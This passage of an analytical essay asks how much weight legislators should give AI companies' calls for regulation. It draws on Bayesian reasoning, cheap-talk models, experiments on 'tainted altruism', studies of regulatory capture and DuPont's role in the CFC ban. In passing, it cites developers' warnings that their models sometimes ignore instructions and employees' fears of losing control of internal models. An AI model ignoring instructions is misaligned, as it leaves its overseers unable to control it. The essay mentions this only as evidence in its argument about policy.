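A listener can weigh a company's warnings in the same way as its conduct, using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier calculations about sincerity. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses the theorem to measure a statement's strength as evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability if it were false. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the statement should change the listener's mind.

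Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that strict AI rules are necessary. A company that would profit from such rules would call for them with probability 0.9 if they were necessary and 0.8 if they weren't. When the company calls for them, her new probability should be

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The table compares this company with two other sources. All the figures are illustrative.

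| Source | Chance of calling for strict rules if they are necessary | Chance if they are not | Belief after a call | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that would profit from the rules | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Expert with little at stake | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Company that would lose from the rules | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

A company that would lose from strict rules often keeps quiet even when they are necessary. When it does call for them, its call is the most persuasive kind, because it would hardly ever make one if the rules were unnecessary. Lawyers call this a statement against interest. A company that would profit from strict rules nearly always asks for them, so its call hardly changes a legislator's mind. Its silence should, because the company must have some reason for not asking.

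Commercial interest therefore weakens a warning but does not make it evidence that there is no danger. If a company would be equally likely to call for rules whether or not the danger is real, the legislator's belief stays at 0.3. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* makes the same point about sources that report at random, which leave a listener's confidence unchanged.

The warning would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to give it when the rules were unnecessary. If the probability of a warning were 0.6 when the rules were needed and 0.8 when they were not, for example, the legislator's belief would fall to 0.24. This could happen if companies asked for strict tests when they knew their models would pass and opposed them when they expected to fail. But such a request would mainly be evidence about the company's own models, and a competitor's could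 still be dangerous. Critics who infer from the companies' profits that the danger is invented need to show that companies are more likely to give warnings when the rules are unnecessary.

Listeners are usually unsure how biased a source is, and Hahn and colleagues treat the source's reliability as another unknown. A warning can then reasonably make a listener take the danger more seriously and trust the source less. Suppose the legislator thinks an executive is equally likely to be candid or to be someone who would call for strict rules whatever the facts. A candid executive, like the disinterested expert, would call for the rules with probability 0.9 if they are necessary and 0.2 if they are not. Averaging the two types gives 0.95 and 0.6, so a call raises her belief that the rules are necessary from 0.3 to 0.40. It also lowers her belief that the executive is candid from 0.5 to 0.29, because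 a candid executive would have been less likely to make the call.

What the source says also matters. Hahn and colleagues argue that a message's strength and its source's reliability multiply each other's effect, and they found this pattern in two experiments. Detailed test results do little to persuade a listener who thinks the company made them up, and a vague remark is weak evidence even from an honest company.

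Repeating a warning adds less evidence than it seems to. VandeHei and Allen end their column on the companies' louder and louder pleas by suggesting that "maybe we should believe them". If three disinterested experts reached the same conclusion independently, the legislator's belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.98. If two of them just repeated the third, it should rise only to 0.66. The three laboratories' statements of 30 November appeared within hours of one another, from leaders who follow each other's work and face similar commercial pressures, so they should count for more than one statement but much less than three independent ones.

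### What can a biased expert credibly say?

The table treats each source's probabilities as fixed, but in practice a company chooses its words knowing that legislators will allow for its bias. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an informed expert sends such messages to a decision maker who wants something slightly different, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

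Suppose, for example, that the danger from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows the true figure. The government wants the strictness of its rule to match the danger. The company wants the rule to be 10 points stricter, because the extra strictness would burden its competitors.

Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, and the company wants rules 10 points stricter than the government would choose. If the government believed exact figures, a company that knew the danger was 50 would report 60. The government would learn to subtract 10, so the company would report 70, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The government then sets strictness at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". If the danger is 20, the company wants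 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the danger is 40, it wants 50 and prefers 65. The cutoff is 30 because at that level of danger the company wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the company can convey. If it wanted a rule only 3 points stricter than the government did, it could credibly distinguish four ranges. If the gap were 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

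The direction of the bias matters too. If the company wanted a rule 10 points weaker than the government did, the dividing line would be at 70 instead of 30. A warning of high danger would then mean that the danger was between 70 and 100, and the government would set the strictness at 85. The government should therefore respond much more strongly to the same warning when it comes from a company that would have preferred to play the danger down.

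Companies can escape these limits by making their claims checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In that situation, a government that knows a company is withholding test results can suspect that they would hurt the company's case. This inference is weaker when the company has another reason for secrecy, such as Anthropic's worry that the evidence it cut from METR's report would help competitors.

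Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that an expert may reveal less when the decision maker has some independent information. A government that runs its own tests may therefore still need a law requiring companies to hand over their results.

### Which way does the companies' interest point?

Commercial interest weakens some warnings more than others. A claim that a model can find security flaws that experts missed also advertises the model to companies that protect computer systems. But if a developer warns that its model sometimes ignores instructions, it is describing a defect. Businesses may hesitate to give such a model access to their accounts, and if the model causes harm, the victims' lawyers can quote the warning as evidence that the developer knew of the fault. A company willing to exaggerate for profit would therefore do better to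 overstate its model's abilities than its disobedience.

But admitting a loss of control does not always hurt a company. If all the leading models have the same fault, customers have no safer model to switch to, and the company that reports the fault may look the most honest. Admitting a specific, recent and embarrassing failure in a product customers already use is therefore better evidence than a general remark that AI is hard to control.

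Warnings about future models do the least harm to a company's business, because nobody can buy these models yet and the warnings imply that the company's products will soon be much better. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is weak evidence coming from OpenAI's leaders, but it is also an argument, and readers can judge for themselves whether people could control something they did not understand.

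The weight a warning deserves also depends on the rule the speaker asks for. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. That statement is compatible with almost any commercial interest because it names no rule. Amodei's warnings should be discounted less when he uses them to defend his costly November plan than when he uses them to defend a disclosure law.

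A warning can be uninformative for reasons other than profit. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, so the company's interests did not create his concern. But someone with a long-held conviction may give the same warning whatever the latest evidence shows, and so may someone with a self-serving bias. Such a warning is sincere but weak evidence, because it is about as likely whether the risk is high or low (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Listeners learn more when the speaker changes their mind or reports a specific result that surprised them.

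### Witnesses with other interests

Nobody who knows much about frontier AI is entirely disinterested, but people's interests point in different directions.

| Source | What they can see | What might make them overstate the danger | What might make them understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who own shares | Unreleased models and internal tests | A workplace where many people share the same fears | The value of their shares, and loyalty |
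| Former employees | The same, until they left | A grievance, or a new job in AI safety | Remaining shares, or a promise not to criticise the company |
| Independent academics | Mostly published models and papers | Research grants and attention | Funding or computing power from AI companies |
| Government institutes | Models that companies let them test | A budget that grows with the danger | A government that wants investment, and dependence on the companies for access |
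| Investors and companies that oppose the rules | Their own products and markets | Little | The cost of complying, or fewer sales |

Employees' fears are some of the best evidence that the companies' warnings are more than marketing. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees with shares would probably lose money if that happened. However, they risk little by talking to a reporter anonymously, and readers can't tell from "many" what proportion of the staff agree. A confidential survey by an outside evaluator would be better evidence.

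Former employees can speak more freely, especially if they have given something up to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant his warnings, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are accurate. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date within months.

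Academics and government institutes have less to gain from any particular rule, so they come closest to the disinterested expert in the earlier example. Their weakness is limited access to the companies' models. An institute that has tested a model can give much better evidence than a professor who has read about it, but if the company can refuse to let the institute test the next one, the institute has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right to test would make both its warnings and its reassurances more believable.

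Commercial interest weakens the claims of regulation's opponents as evidence, just as it weakens those of its advocates. Suppose an investor in AI start-ups would call strict rules unnecessary with probability 0.9 if they were unnecessary and 0.8 if they were necessary. If the investor calls them unnecessary, the legislator's belief that they are necessary should fall only from 0.3 to about 0.28. She has to judge the investor's figures on compliance costs separately, since she may be able to check those.

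Warnings are stronger evidence when people with opposed interests agree on them. If an open-weight developer and a company that sells access to closed models both said that a certain capability was too dangerous to release, a wish to gain at the other's expense could hardly explain both statements.

### What evidence do businesses give regulators?

Regulators do not have to take a speaker's word when the speaker cites sources they can look up. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people cite such sources in comments to US federal agencies. It covered 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, from ten agencies, that had all led to a government response such as a report or guidance. Removing duplicates, attachments and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments.

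They used a language model to find the citations. When they tested it on documents they had labelled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type. They then compared comments of equal length, allowing for differences between organisations and topics. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows how the other groups compared.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
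|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses relied mainly on websites and cited 83% fewer research articles than websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did.

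These results count against one theory of regulatory capture, in which businesses overwhelm agencies with technical information. Tran and colleagues think businesses rely more on assertion and their own standing, which would mean they more often ask regulators to trust them. But the website category could include developers' technical reports as well as news stories and blog posts, so a low number of research citations doesn't necessarily mean businesses provided little technical evidence. The study also covers businesses of every kind and doesn't show how Anthropic or OpenAI compares with other businesses.

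Tran and colleagues' data do not support the sharp contrast they draw between businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before a regulator, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. The study did not record which policies the comments favoured or how they used their sources, and a campaign group can cite fifty studies that all support the same conclusion. The study also cannot establish the researchers' suggestion that businesses may call for "evidence-based policymaking" to delay regulation, because citation counts do not measure motive.

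Businesses did not cite their own work significantly more often than other groups did. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator judging how independent a comment's evidence is would therefore do better to check who produced the sources than what kind of organisation sent the comment.

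## Why do people judge a good act more harshly when it also pays?

In several experiments, people thought worse of someone who did good and gained from it than of someone who gained without doing any good. Newman and Cain (2014) named this the tainted-altruism effect in *Tainted Altruism*.

In their first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who spent several hours a week volunteering at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, the shelter group rated him 4.75 and the coffee shop group rated him 5.62, although his motive was the same. A third group read both versions and rated him about equally in each.

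In another experiment, 93 people imagined that they ran either a charity or a corporation and had to choose a fundraiser. One candidate, Daniel, earned 5% of whatever he raised. The other charged a flat $10,000 but usually raised less. People who imagined running the charity gave up an average of $173,470 of its income to avoid hiring Daniel, while those who imagined running the corporation gave up $59,090.

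### A missing comparison

Newman and Cain think the effect depends on what people compare the act with. When someone does good for selfish reasons, people imagine him doing the same good unselfishly, and he falls short of that. When he is simply selfish, it does not occur to them that he could have helped anyone.

To test this, they asked 145 people about Frank Mulberry, a department-store owner who wanted publicity. He either gave millions of dollars to a children's hospital or spent the money on advertising. Some people also read a reminder that he could have done the other thing. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The table shows Mulberry's average ratings out of nine.

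| What Mulberry did | Newman and Cain | Alcala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to the hospital | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| Bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| Gave to the hospital, with a reminder that he could have bought advertising | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising, with a reminder that he could have given to charity | 5.49 | 5.58 |

In both experiments, the reminder reversed the effect. Without the reminder, the difference in the original experiment fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Alcala and colleagues found a large difference in their replication, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.84. Cohen's *d* divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

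Newman and Cain also tested a real campaign, in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Of the 206 people who rated Gap, those who read only about the donation gave it 7.12 for morality. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half gave it 5.93, about the same as people who had not heard of the campaign (5.86). Mentioning the profit also reduced how much people liked and trusted Gap, to 5.16, below the 5.74 from those who had not heard of the campaign.

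### Which gains do people hold against a helper?

In 2016, Tamar Makov and George Newman found a similar reaction to the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. According to Collins's *Environmentally Conscious Advertising Can Backfire*, 463 people saw either an ordinary advertisement or an environmental one that urged customers to buy less, along with an article about what the company had gained. Patagonia's average rating was between 6 and 6.3 out of 9 in most conditions, but 5.4 when people saw the environmental advertisement and read that it had increased profits.

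People may be more tolerant of companies than of individuals. Lin-Healy and Small (2013), in *Nice Guys Finish Last and Guys in Last Are Nice*, asked 175 students what it means to be a good person or a good company. The students tended to reject the idea that a good person benefits from their deeds or is motivated by a wish to benefit. They were neutral about the same statements about companies.

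People also consider whether the helper wanted the gain. Carlson and Zaki (2018), in *Good deeds gone bad*, gave people short descriptions of good deeds, such as giving blood. Some descriptions said the helper acted to get a benefit, and others said the benefit merely followed. The table shows the results of their second study, which had 406 participants and used a scale from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic).

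| Benefit | It merely followed | It was the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | 2.66 | −0.96 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | 2.65 | −0.48 |
| Emotional, such as feeling good | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Helping someone else | 3.25 | 3.80 |

Neutral acts, such as going to the cinema, scored 0.32. People therefore rated someone who gave blood for a gift card as more selfish than someone who went to the cinema. But a donor who happened to receive a gift card lost little credit (*d* = 0.32, compared with 2.88 when the card was the motive). Harrell and Traeger (2026), in *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, confirmed that people rate self-interested helpers below those who do not help at all.

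Most of these experiments are weaker evidence about mixed motives than they seem. Mulberry gives to the hospital for publicity, and the description doesn't mention any concern for the children. Like Kant's shopkeeper, he has only a selfish motive, whereas Bruno would also have wanted to help. The Gap experiment is more relevant to AI companies because it left the company's motives open. When participants learned of the profit, the company lost the moral credit for its campaign, but they rated it no less moral than if it had run no campaign.

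### Is the reaction a mistake?

People who react this way rank an act with better results below one with worse results. The hospital gets millions of dollars if Mulberry donates and nothing if he advertises. People also change their minds when they see both options, or when they are reminded of something they could have worked out for themselves.

The reaction can do harm. Newman and Cain describe Dan Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, the criticism was so fierce that the company soon collapsed. Pallotta said donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

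The clearest mistakes in these judgments occur when the benefit depends on luck. Lin-Healy and Small asked 104 people about a football fan who paid $75 to enter a charity raffle for a dinner with two players. They rated him 5.42 out of seven for kindness and generosity if he lost, but only 4.75 if he won. When the fan entered the raffle by buying a souvenir helmet, winning made no difference to his rating. In a similar experiment with 167 people, a maker of snow-removal supplies paid for a cleaner manufacturing process. People thought the company less socially responsible if heavy snow then increased its profits. The fan and the company had no control over these outcomes, so neither outcome was evidence of character.

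People also made the reverse mistake. They estimated that a fan who entered the raffle out of concern for poor children had a 9% chance of winning, and that one who entered to meet the players had a 20% chance.

The best defence of the reaction is that people were judging character. Those who read about the volunteer at the homeless shelter thought him less moral, but they did not think his work less beneficial than work at the coffee shop. Carlson and Zaki suggest that people take a selfish motive as a sign that the helper may be generous only under certain conditions. This is close to Kant's reason for denying that the shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

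But a bad motive explains only why a helper gets no credit, not why people judge him more harshly than someone who helps nobody. The volunteer at the coffee shop has the same motive and is no more likely than the helper to be generous in future.

Suspicion of deceit explains this better. In the replication by Alcala and colleagues, people rated Mulberry as more deceptive when he gave to the hospital than when he advertised (5.06 versus 3.36 out of nine). *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for good acts that cost the person something. They assume that anyone who does good is claiming these rewards, so someone who secretly profits seems to be cheating.

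Hafenbrädl tested this in six experiments with 4,732 people. In one, 798 Americans read about the volunteer at the shelter or the coffee shop. He again scored lower at the shelter (*d* = 0.39), but the difference disappeared when he told the woman beforehand that he was there only because he wanted to date her. In another, 601 people read about a resort owner who cleaned up a beach to please tourists. He scored 6.53 out of nine if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it, although he made the same money either way. An owner who instead renovated his kitchen scored 7.15.

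Deceit may also explain some of the hostility to profitable environmental measures. *The role of deception in stimulating negative evaluations* reports five studies suggesting that people object when a company's actions differ from what its environmental policy implied. In experiments with an imaginary phone company, people rated the company much lower if it collected old phones for recycling and resold them without telling the owners. Whether it made a profit had little effect on the ratings.

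Hafenbrädl considers the reaction useful, because praise would stop encouraging good deeds that require sacrifice if people could also earn it for profitable ones. That is a plausible defence of the general habit, but it does not justify every case. The raffle winner deceived nobody, and the charity's managers knew what Daniel would earn. By turning him down, they lost money that could have helped people.

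It is reasonable to think less of an AI company that presents a rule as a pure sacrifice while expecting it to hurt competitors, but it would be a mistake to think less of a company only because the rule was unexpectedly profitable.

### Should a company admit what it stands to gain?

The experiments described here are useful to a company deciding whether to admit its commercial interest, because several of them compared people who disclosed a gain with people who hid one. However, none involved an AI company or a request for regulation.

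The closest parallel is an experiment in which 1,195 people read about Alex, the owner of a small drug company. She expects a new drug to earn $7 million, and in some versions she also plans to give it free to poor people in developing countries. Hafenbrädl found that people rated her morality 6.32 out of nine when she told potential lenders about the free drugs but not the profit, and 7.99 when she told them about both. When she had no plan to give anything away, she scored 7.45. Alex could also have mixed motives, since the description does not say that she cares only about money.

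Admitting a gain does less to restore trust. In Hafenbrädl's last experiment, 1,522 people each received 30 cents and could send some of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Before deciding how much to send, most senders learned whether their partner had given an earlier bonus to charity. Some partners had first refused, then donated in return for a larger bonus. The table shows the difference between what people sent and what they had been willing to send before they knew anything about their partner.

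| What the partner did | Change in the amount sent |
|---|---|
| Donated without a further bonus, and said so | +0.9 cents |
| Donated only for a further bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 cents |
| Refused to donate, and sent a friendly message that did not mention it | −4.6 cents |
| Donated only for a further bonus, and mentioned only the donation | −5.6 cents |
| Refused to donate, and admitted it | −6.8 cents |

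Partners who admitted the bonus lost about half as much trust as those who hid it, but people still trusted them less than a partner they knew nothing about. Being open did not help partners who had refused to donate. Likewise, an AI company that admits its commercial interest should expect people to think it more honest, but not to trust it as they would a disinterested expert.

In this experiment, people always found out about the hidden bonus. A company whose gain stayed secret would avoid this penalty, so the results support disclosure only when others are likely to discover the gain. Frontier developers should assume others will discover it, because competitors and journalists already look for commercial motives behind their proposals.

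A company should be specific when it admits a commercial interest. If it already pays for outside tests and its competitors do not, it could say so when it asks for a law requiring such tests, and estimate what the law would cost itself and its competitors. Amodei has done something like this by acknowledging that Anthropic's reputation attracts recruits. Legislators would learn much less from a general remark that safety is good for business.

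A company could also remind people what else it could have done. In *Not Better Than Nothing*, Day reports Newman's advice that organisations put their good deeds in a broad context. Anthropic, for example, could point out that it could have opposed SB 53, as OpenAI did. The reminder would be fair if opposing the bill was a real option, but it would not show why Anthropic chose to support it.

Gaskell, in *Positive ESG Messages Can Backfire*, describes research from Berkeley's Haas business school, which found that companies' messages about their good deeds can remind people of corporate scandals and reduce support for policies that help business. If people think a law would mainly help an AI company, the company could therefore make the law less popular by praising its own safety record while asking for it.

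Disclosing a commercial interest may help a company more than its audience. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Legislators should therefore check an executive's claims about AI just as carefully after the executive has admitted a commercial interest.

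## If the rules are good, does it matter why companies want them?

If legislators check an AI company's claims and conclude that the rule it wants would protect people, should they still hold the company's commercial interest against the rule? John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason not to in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Someone who saves another person from drowning, he wrote, does what is morally right whether they act from duty or in the hope of payment; the person rescued is equally safe either way.

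John Llewelyn Davies, a clergyman, objected that a tyrant might save an enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote to the 1864 edition that the tyrant's act differs from an ordinary rescuer's because it is only the first step in something much worse. Mill distinguished intention, which is what a person sets out to do, from motive, which is the feeling that makes the person want to do it. The tyrant has a different intention from the rescuer. A motive does not change the morality of an act "when it makes no difference in the act".

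That condition often fails in lobbying. Unlike a swimmer, who can only bring the person ashore or not, a company can choose among many versions of a law, and its motive may determine which one it asks for.

### Putting self-interest to work

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we expect our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not from their kindness. This works because customers can taste the meat and buy elsewhere next time. Smith was much warier when merchants and manufacturers asked for laws. He thought their interest was never exactly the same as the public's, and advised legislators to examine their proposals "with the most suspicious attention". Mill could have agreed with this, since Smith did not advise rejecting the proposals.

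In his November essay, Amodei compares Smith's invisible hand to what he calls the "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build the unsafe kind. His main example is recruiting. Companies that lose candidates over a safety practice, he writes, nearly always take more interest in it. Even a company that doesn't care about safety has a financial reason to adopt a practice that costs $10 million a year if lacking it costs $15 million in lost recruits.

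But the same company would prefer a $2 million imitation if recruits couldn't tell the difference. Market forces should therefore spread safety practices that outsiders can see and value, but do much less to spread secret or tedious ones. Amodei does not claim that market forces are sufficient. He calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real" and also asks for a law.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin went further than Mill or Smith, arguing that a useful motive could give an act moral worth. He was writing about consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right. According to the philosophy blog post *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction* (2018), he proposed that consequentialists should count the motives it would be best for people to have as the "right reasons" for acting. Suppose profit-seeking executives protected the public better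 than conscientious ones because they responded faster to fines. On Sharadin's account, their wish for profit could then give their safety work moral worth.

The blog post objects that Sharadin confuses fortunate motives with fitting ones. Imagine a demon who will destroy the world unless you swallow a pill that makes you as vicious as he is. A good person would swallow it and come to want to make innocent people suffer. That desire would be fortunate, since it saves the world, but nobody would think it deserved praise. On the usual view, morality could oblige us to act unworthily, which Sharadin counts against the view. The post replies that in the demon's case morality plainly does oblige us to become people who will act unworthily.

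The objection seems right about praise. But Sharadin's question about which motives produce good results is more useful to a legislature. Fines, liability and inspections can lead companies pursuing profit to protect the public, whether or not their executives deserve moral credit.

### When the motive changes the rule

A company's motive can still affect the results. It may influence which version of the rule the company backs, and it may lead the company to withdraw its support once the rule is no longer profitable or to exploit the gratitude it has earned.

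Suppose a strong version of a rule would prevent 80 deaths and cost a company $50 million, while a weak version would prevent 30 deaths and earn the company $20 million by improving its reputation. If the company cares only about profit, it will back the weak version over both the strong one and no rule at all. It can truthfully say that the weak version saves lives, although the strong version would save 50 more.

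Legislators who can pass nothing without the company should accept its help, because saving 30 lives is better than saving none. But suppose that by holding out they would get either the strong rule, with probability *p*, or nothing. Holding out would then save 80*p* lives on average, so they should do it if 80*p* is greater than 30, or *p* is above 37.5%. The company's motive doesn't affect this calculation, but it gives legislators a reason to look first for a stronger version that the company has not mentioned.

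### What studies of capture have found

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. Dickinson lists Metcalf's reasons as rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few hands. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf warns that captured rules could entrench the largest companies, and finds the existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. He shows why legislators should be careful, but does not measure how often capture happens. Dickinson adds that the danger does not make all regulation futile.

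For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts who watch the lobbying. The experts were mostly American and came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and the researchers kept the experts anonymous so that they could speak freely.

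Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses worth protecting. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

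The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes support rules. One thought that some companies put public safety first. Another thought that sincere supporters can end up serving people with more selfish aims. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new expense and forces competitors to catch up. The staffer's explanation fits the example of the weak rule, because a law that matches a company's current practice doesn't require that company to be any safer.

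The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Companies set the agenda by, for example, promoting their own safety policies as the model for regulation, or moving the debate into technical details where they know more than anyone else. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

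These findings have limits. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they deliberately left out ways in which industry influence might help the public. The interviews took place before American states passed any of the laws discussed here. The remark that AI companies had no successful business to protect is now out of date.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted cases in the news instead. It listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

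They found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was evading the law, which included breaking or misreading copyright, privacy, competition and labour law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

Birhane and colleagues make clear that the total of 249 does not measure how captured AI regulation is. The 25 shared articles came from a collection about corporate influence and yielded about 3.2 instances each, compared with 2.3 in the Reuters articles. The count also depended heavily on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Many of the instances are also not capture in the usual sense. For example, a company that ignores copyright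 law may do serious harm, but it has not obtained a rule that works against the public.

Both studies suggest that the usual danger is too little regulation, while Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is about too much. The studies cannot show that he is wrong, because they describe the industry in general and end before the companies asked for binding tests. But they give legislators a reason to check what a company's bill leaves out as carefully as what it imposes on others.

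### DuPont and the ozone layer

Older industries provide complete cases, in which a company asked for a rule, got one and then operated under it. The most encouraging case involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the market. It later supported an international ban on its own product, but took a long time to do so.

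| Date | What DuPont did |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Promised to stop making CFCs if they threatened health |
| 1976–80 | Identified a substitute, HFC-134a, and patented a way to make it |
| Early 1980s | Largely stopped its research on substitutes as the threat of regulation faded |
| 1986 | Joined other producers in endorsing mild international limits |
| Early March 1988 | Told senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts |
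| Late March 1988 | Announced, after a new scientific review, that it would stop making CFCs |
| January 1990 | Testified against ending production by July 1996 |

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable. International limits offered DuPont and a few other producers new markets in more profitable chemicals, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

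A limit on supply could also make the old product more profitable. Suppose an industry sells 100 million kilograms of a gas at $1 a kilogram and makes it for 90 cents, for a profit of $10 million. If a treaty halves production and the price rises to $1.50, the profit becomes $30 million. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that DuPont's executives came to see that limits would raise prices and push customers towards its substitutes. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said the industry makes its money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Congress took back some of the gain by taxing CFCs from 1990.

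Historians disagree about how much this explains. Dialogue Earth emphasizes the role of substitutes, noting that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on them around the time of the treaty. Grist (2011) disputes that account, describing the industry's cautious endorsement in August 1986 as a response to the scientific evidence, "not a bit about availability of alternatives". DuPont had said only that substitutes would need years of work and a higher price, and campaigners and officials made this sound more hopeful than it was. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, likewise thought the treaty prompted the search for substitutes, not the other way round.

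The dates in the table suggest that DuPont changed its position when the science, the threat of regulation and its commercial interests all favoured doing so. The prospect of a new product was not enough to make it want a ban, since it knew of a promising substitute by 1980 and still let the research lapse. Concern about the ozone layer does not explain its conduct well either. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, quotes the letter of March 1988 in which the company's chair denied the need for dramatic cuts, six months after governments had signed the treaty.

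Which rules DuPont backed also depended on what it could sell. In 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont predicted "severe economic and social disruption" if CFC production had to end by July 1996. Industrial countries stopped nearly all production six months before that date, and the disruption did not follow. The makers of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, had nothing to gain from a ban. They fought its phase-out alongside American farmers, and the United States pressed for exemptions.

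The law nevertheless turned out very well. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only that CFC production and use fall by half. Governments then tightened it several times, every country in the United Nations joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. The people who benefit from this have no reason to mind that DuPont made money. The main defect was that HFC-134a and other HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well.

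DuPont supported that phase-out too. Its former coolant business, Chemours, had by then invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of chemicals. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours sought the US government's help both to promote these and to hold off alternatives that were better for the environment. This is a more precise version of the worry that a company will stop supporting regulation when doing so is no longer profitable. A company that has invested in a substitute has good reason to defend the existing ban for years, perhaps more reliably than a company moved by conscience, but it may then oppose the next improvement.

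### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

The cigarette maker Philip Morris is a much less comforting precedent. In the 1990s it sued to stop the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. It won in the Supreme Court in March 2000 and soon began asking Congress to give the agency some of the power the company had sued to block.

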